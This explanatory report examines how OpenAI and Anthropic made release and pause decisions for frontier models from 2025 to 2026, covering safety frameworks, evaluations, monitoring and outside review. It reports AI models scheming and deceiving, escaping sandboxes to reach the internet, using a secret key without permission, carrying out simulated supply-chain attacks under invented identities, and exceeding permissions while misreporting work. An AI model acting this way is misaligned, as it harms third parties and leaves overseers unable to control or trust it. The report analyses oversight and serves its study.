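The open-weight model was due in June. Sam Altman, the chief executive, first delayed it for a reason unrelated to safety, an unexpected research result, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). In July he delayed it again without setting a new date. He said that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".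 Aidan Clark, a head of research at the company, also wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Neither of them said that a test had found a problem.

Attackers can alter an open model, so testing it only as released would not have shown how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, as harmful as it could. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version on biology, with a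 web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the altered model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged below that threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It outscored the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version did slightly worse than o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could break into any of five simulated networks unaided. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model was below "High" in both areas.

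OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work but not to repeat it, later explaining that this was because the training was so expensive. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, could recommend only changes that would take at most 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether the release was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published what score would count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI kept to them or reinterpreted them.

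This mattered because the result was fairly close. METR notes that o3 had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold because it covered real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it. OpenAI also built a new test from unpublished procedures, and every model scored below the test's expert baseline of 36.4 per cent. Without that new test, keeping the only one o3 had not passed would look suspicious.

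OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the altered model generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open model it had for comparison. The comparison became more favourable to release when two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out before OpenAI had finished testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that, with these included, OpenAI's model would not significantly advance the state of the art.

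The comparison probably understated how dangerous the rival models could be, because OpenAI had not given them the extra training it gave its own model. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the argument. If each company releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, together they can reach a level of danger that none of them would have accepted in one step.

OpenAI released both models on 5 August, about three weeks after the date it had given up.

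### What could be undone

| | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Update, April 2025 | Open model, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Launch date set by leaders | Routine update, not announced | Launch planned for the following week |
| Evidence | One week of tests, no alarming result reported | Good scores, uneasy testers | Scores from a deliberately harmful version |
| Could OpenAI withdraw it? | Yes | Yes, in about a day | No |
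| Decision | Launched on time | Launched, then withdrew | Delayed about three weeks, then launched |

OpenAI was most cautious about the release it could not reverse, which makes sense under the rule for holding. If a company can withdraw a model, the loss L is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the days until withdrawal. Suppose a faulty model does $5 million of harm a day and a delay costs $40 million. If the company withdraws the model after four days, L is $20 million, and holding is not worthwhile even if the fault is certain. If copies stay in use for two years instead, L is $3.65 billion, and a 1.1 per cent chance of the fault is enough to justify the delay.

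The three releases also differed in ways other than reversibility. The open model was free to download, so a delay probably cost OpenAI less in lost sales, and by then the company had already experienced the criticism of 2024 and the failure in April 2025.

Withdrawing a model also protects people only if someone notices the harm quickly and the harm stops when the model goes. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, but harm to a small number of vulnerable users took much longer to recognise, and by then many people were attached to GPT-4o. The company tried to retire the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. It later announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Shortly before that date, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who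 had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Those lawsuits do not measure the effect of the April update, which was in use for only a few days, and the courts have yet to decide what caused the harm. Withdrawal would not remedy a biological attack, because the attacker would need the model's help only once.

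## Anthropic, 2025 and 2026: safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic prepared for a bad test result in 2025 by building stronger safeguards before it knew whether it would need them, whereas OpenAI had prepared for one in 2024 by keeping an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards after its tests could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. It then rewrote the policy that set out when it had to stop, and in April 2026 it gave a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners.

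### What the policy required in May 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a safety framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Anthropic model before Opus 4 had needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 adds defences against people who persistently try to misuse a model, and against criminals and other non-state groups that might steal its weights.

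A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compares what such a person, given funding and up to a year, could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. If the company cannot show that a model is well below this threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it.

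If the stronger safeguards are not ready, version 2.2 also allows Anthropic to use quicker interim measures, but only if they give the same level of assurance. Otherwise Anthropic must withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one. It must also stop training models of similar or greater ability until it meets the ASL-3 security standard.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, have the authority to hold a release. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults about changes to the policy. Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to say so publicly and press the US government to act.

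### Opus 4 and the threshold Anthropic could not rule out

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) outlines one of Anthropic's biological tests, a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

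A trial this small can detect a large effect but cannot rule out a moderate one. Suppose the marks within each group typically vary by 20 percentage points. With ten people in each group, the standard error of the difference between their average marks is

20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 9 points.

Even if both groups scored the same on average, the true benefit of using Claude could be as high as about 18 points. The trial also measured a written plan produced in two days, whereas the threshold concerns what someone could build in a year. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations were question sets that a computer could mark, which are easy to compare between models. For the other kinds, companies published too little for anyone to know what the scores meant.

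Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models in internal tests. He said that someone could try to make something like Covid, and that the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible". Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, and described the safeguards as precautionary and provisional. Under the policy's burden of proof, that doubt was enough to require them.

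The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic added slower, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that bypass a model's safeguards. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began work on the safeguards when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected a later model soon would. When the results on Opus 4 were unclear, Anthropic could therefore release it with safeguards and without a long delay. If the company had started only then, it would have had to choose between waiting and releasing with weak protection, and it would have had a strong reason to read the results favourably.

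Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also reported an adverse finding about Opus 4. An early version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model". Anthropic released a later version. A reader commenting on an article about the launch thought it strange that Anthropic had not asked Apollo to test the later version too.

### Two edits before the release

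That article, Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), mainly accused Anthropic of abandoning a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The commitment was meant to ensure that the company knew what the next level of danger looked like before reaching it. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards when ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

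A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy did specify which capabilities would call for ASL-4. One of these, in version 2.2, is the ability to raise a team of newly qualified biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. But Lovely pointed out that the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to ASL-4.

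*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) confirms in its change log that Anthropic gave up this promise. In the entry for 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release, the company wrote that defining the next level's evaluations in advance would add unnecessary complexity, because thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. Whether Anthropic did this quietly is more debatable, because the main version history did not mention the change but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

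Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise did not depend on any test result, which counts in its favour. But it was already preparing ASL-3 safeguards, so it must have known that it would soon have to keep the promise. Dropping it also made the release harder to check. When Anthropic announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4, outsiders had no previously published test by which to judge that claim.

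The other edit came on 14 May, when version 2.2 narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined in the policy as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this.

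The argument is reasonable, but it was equally reasonable in October 2024, and Anthropic adopted it eight days before first releasing a model under the standard. Unlike the officials who read the Pressler amendment narrowly, Anthropic could change the wording of the rule it had to meet. No public evidence shows whether the company would have failed the older standard.

### From fixed limits to comparisons with rivals

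In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to treat the model as over the threshold if it could not rule this out. Two weeks later, on 24 February, the company replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*.

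| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot rule out a threshold | Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed it | Anthropic discusses in a published Risk Report whether it believes the model has crossed it |
| Safeguards fall short | Equally strong interim measures, or withdrawal | Compulsory delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
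| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with approval from the board and the trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Outside reviewers | Give advice | Must review some reports, but can only comment |

Anthropic must delay if it has "clear evidence" that it is well ahead of its competitors in building a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. It must also delay if it has "strong evidence" that all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are weaker. The policy does not require delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

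The burden of proof has therefore changed, because Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay when it is unsure about the competition. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The safeguards for Opus 4 are an exception, because the company still promises to maintain or improve them.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its influence. In terms of the rule (p − q) × L > D + C, a pause by Anthropic would hardly lower the probability of disaster if rivals would soon cause one anyway. American officials justified aid to Pakistan with a similar argument, and both arguments have the weakness of being hard to disprove. Requiring approval from the board and the trust partly remedies this. GovAI, an AI governance research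 group, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes several. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated tool had run five million times without detecting it.

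Mythos Preview could also exploit the flaws it found. On a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before making models like Mythos Preview widely available.

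Anthropic does not seem to have publicly promised a release date before the finding, unlike the organisations behind Challenger and Starliner, which had made public promises before the findings about the O-rings and thrusters. The Decoder's account of the announcement mentions no earlier date, and neither does *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay that criticises the delay at length. In the rule for holding, C was therefore close to zero, and Anthropic had to weigh only lost sales and the other drawbacks of waiting against the danger. Its caution fits the idea that organisations act more readily on a finding when they have promised less, but this is one case, and the evidence of danger was also unusually concrete.

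US export controls delayed a wider release, which followed under the name Claude Fable. By November 2026, Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, while organisations working in those fields could apply to use Mythos.

### Restraint, publicity or a harmful delay

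The restricted release was arguably costly restraint, because Anthropic's policy did not require it. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised only to study cyber attacks and consider staged access, and version 3.4 has no threshold for them. Anthropic gave up months of general sales while OpenAI was reportedly weeks away from a strong new model. OpenAI later delayed its model Astra over similar fears. But Anthropic's sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because the $100 million in credits was an upper limit and computing time costs a company less to provide than its list price. Many of the partners were also large potential customers, who would have to pay once the credits ran out.

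Others suspected that the restricted release was a publicity stunt. In 2019 OpenAI had called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it in full nine months later after the feared harms had not appeared. Simon Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", and the famous companies on the partner list added to that effect. Most of the impressive figures about the model also came from Anthropic.

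Willison thought that this time the caution was probably justified, even if it was also good publicity. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had suddenly stopped being obvious rubbish. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them. Both were describing AI tools in general, not Mythos Preview, but their experience makes Anthropic's claims more believable. The restriction was also still in force in late June, after the announcement had brought most of its publicity.

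The argument that the delay did harm is more interesting, because it accepts that the model was powerful. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that companies use their models internally before they sell them. If a future model can automate AI research, it will shape its successors before its own release. If it has harmful goals or serves a small group of people, it may do the decisive damage before the public sees anything. Delaying only the public release leaves this danger in place and widens the gap between the models the company has and the ones everyone else knows about. Politicians and the public then have less warning, outside researchers have less capable models to study, and power is more concentrated.

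The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. It lists several objections to this view. A delay probably reduces short-term misuse. Public release also helps rival companies speed up their own research, which the essay describes as perhaps the biggest drawback of release. And a delayed release might make it easier to win support for slowing development later.

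For cyber attacks, the value of the extra time depends largely on how fast defenders repair flaws. If the partners repair 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each week, they will have repaired 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent after twelve weeks. At 1 per cent a week, they will have repaired only 11 per cent, and attackers with a similar model would find nearly as much to exploit as before. The limited release helped only the owners of software that the partners examined, and the essay expresses doubt that such releases bring most of the benefits of a public one.

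A delay of a few months still looks defensible for a model that found so many repairable flaws. The essay's argument about internal use is stronger, because keeping the model from the public did nothing to prevent incidents while Anthropic was using it internally. That use began on 24 February, and during it an early version of Mythos got out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models, but with worse consequences when it did.

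### METR's resident evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic let outsiders see some of that internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use as part of that access. Employees may talk to the six evaluators much as they would to colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

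METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can insist on removing information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less favourable terms; SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

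The evaluators cannot stop a release. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect. Bank examiners, unlike these evaluators, are backed by a regulator with legal powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the terms appeared, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close socially to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR can still make a bad decision public, which could make that decision more damaging for Anthropic.

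A separate review by METR, published on 5 November, gives some idea of how this might work. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

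METR still published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. It found that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

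That threshold had changed shortly before. Anthropic counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated if it runs at double the normal rate, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to speed up further. On 8 July it clarified that a steady or slowing overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, but its range of 1.3 to 3 times left it unclear whether the threshold had been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. Crossing it would make outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports and trigger the rules on delay. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to treat such an unclear result as a crossing, but under version 3.4 those duties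 begin only when Anthropic itself decides that its models have crossed the threshold.

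## OpenAI in 2026: Astra delayed and released, GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled

When Anthropic dropped most of its compulsory pauses in February 2026, OpenAI still had a safety framework under which it would stop developing a sufficiently dangerous model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level. It confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. On 28 September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model exceeded its permissions and gave inaccurate accounts of its work.

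### The Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three groups of abilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Each group has two thresholds. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry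 out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it fixed in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs these results with other evidence and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase OpenAI doesn't define with a number. The group then makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, though the board's safety committee can still halt a release.

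The group must be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release, so at that stage the burden of proof is on those who want to release. The framework is less strict about unclear capability results. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start work on safeguards but does not have to treat the model as having crossed it, whereas Anthropic did so under its 2025 policy.

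OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it released Astra.

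### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that in July 2026 two other OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had been testing the two models' hacking ability with a set of problems called ExploitGym.

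OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let the runs resume one by one under stricter controls. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. No release date was public at that point. A White House official told the news site Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

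OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company also described new automated monitoring that checks a model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

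The largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch came 27 days after the first announcement.

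### What the tests found

The most direct evidence of Critical capability came from a test in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke through the browser's defences in 29 hours, though on a build that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. It took another 12 hours to break through the public version's defences. In the operating system, it found previously unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

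Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks. That result is weaker evidence, because some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. On one problem, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

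| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Break-ins to software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Refusals of hacking requests disguised to get past safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks on a planted target outside the assigned task | 55% | 0% |
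| Attempts to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets" (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own results, but both may be right, because the tests used different targets and OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and many hours to work. Still, the framework's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's detailed account covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI took the cautious reading, though a company that wanted to avoid the Critical classification could have argued that two was not many, much as State Department lawyers used the ambiguity of "possess". By then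 OpenAI also believed that its safeguards were ready, so admitting that Astra was Critical no longer prevented a release.

Later evidence supports the rating. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

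### What the safeguards achieved

OpenAI guarded against misuse mainly by limiting who could use Astra's hacking capabilities. In one test, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build demonstration attacks, while Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders, completed 92 per cent.

Refusals alone would not have been enough. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once with a probability of

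1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI chose the requests in this test because they had worked on earlier models. Still, the calculation explains why the company added separate systems to block dangerous answers and restricted suspicious accounts. Four outside firms then tried to defeat these protections, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added defences against them.

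The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked to, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had. To test for this, OpenAI added a tempting target outside the assigned task to the hardest ExploitGym problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in more than half the runs, but Astra never did. In a simulated coding job, however, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking permission, it extracted a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

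### How much OpenAI paused

| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| At Critical, "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | Paused some training, and Astra work that did not meet new security rules; continued smaller training runs and tests |
| Models that have reached, or are forecast to reach, Critical need extra safeguards during development | Isolated its test environments and monitored all use of Astra with tools |
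| It expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework; confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical |

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, though on a strict reading it should have. The company can reply that on 7 August it knew only that Astra might be Critical, and that by the time it was sure, it had specified the safeguards. But if that reply is accepted, the halt might never apply, because a company could build its safeguards while the model was only possibly Critical and confirm the level once they were ready. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

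The halt was presumably meant to prevent work on a very dangerous model without adequate protection. OpenAI seems to have followed that purpose more closely than the wording, since it stopped the work that failed its new rules. Outsiders have trouble checking this because OpenAI described the safeguards it had chosen for Astra but did not set out a general Critical standard in its September announcements to compare them with.

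The pause also came late. OpenAI tightened its research systems only after its models had broken into Hugging Face's. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on internal use of advanced models and on its main training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. It paused training for two weeks in response to the break-in, not the finding about Astra. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which would mean that it had weaker safeguards on its own use of its models than on its customers' use.

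In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but that "neither is stopping." In the article, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate but thought its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify a model's conduct internally. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argued that it matters whether companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they delay for a fixed period.

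OpenAI emphasised that the new controls had required engineering work and delayed research. The pause also set it apart from Anthropic, which had announced a few days earlier that its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the pause might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for similar reasons in April, but had restricted access to a finished model, whereas OpenAI also held back training.

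OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, its most advanced training now runs with no live internet connection, and staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The second pause suggests that the August controls were incomplete, and that OpenAI had become quicker to stop its own work.

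### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

AISI's tests before the release produced the most worrying evidence about Astra's conduct. AISI tested whether the model would leave a hacking exercise and attack outsiders. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. The internet was simulated, so Astra could not reach any real system.

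Astra sometimes tried to slip malicious code into open-source software that its target might depend on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It invented identities and made useful contributions to a project to win the developers' trust. Such attacks appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

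The second figure is much better, but it is based on only two cases in 500, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 70. Most users also do not list everything that a model must leave alone. Astra often requested permission, but in 27 per cent of runs it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes when it had identified them as automated.

AISI's own post on the evaluation, published on 28 September, reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's system card gives the numbers for Astra but no comparison with those models, and elsewhere describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader of the card could easily have assumed that Astra had improved on AISI's test too.

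The two accounts are compatible because they concern different tests. OpenAI planted specific targets next to the assigned problem, while AISI gave the model what looked like the whole internet. Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone without learning to do so more generally. A more capable model may also attempt long attacks that a weaker one would never plan, so its conduct could look worse only because its ability had increased, though this makes little difference to the developer whose project it attacks.

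The best argument for discounting AISI's result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and it might behave better when it believed the victims were real. AISI accepted that this would weaken the evidence. But it also knew of models from other companies that had wrongly described part of a real environment as simulated before attacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one of its own tests that summer in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

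OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning less informative than its predecessor's, which makes misconduct harder to detect. It released the model anyway because it judged that Astra respected restrictions better overall, and it extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. OpenAI disclosed both findings in the system card on launch day. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI gave AISI's result enough weight, because the card does not explain how the Safety Advisory Group compared that result with the favourable ones.

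### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. On 28 September the company confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal that it had abandoned the release. OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products, was the next day.

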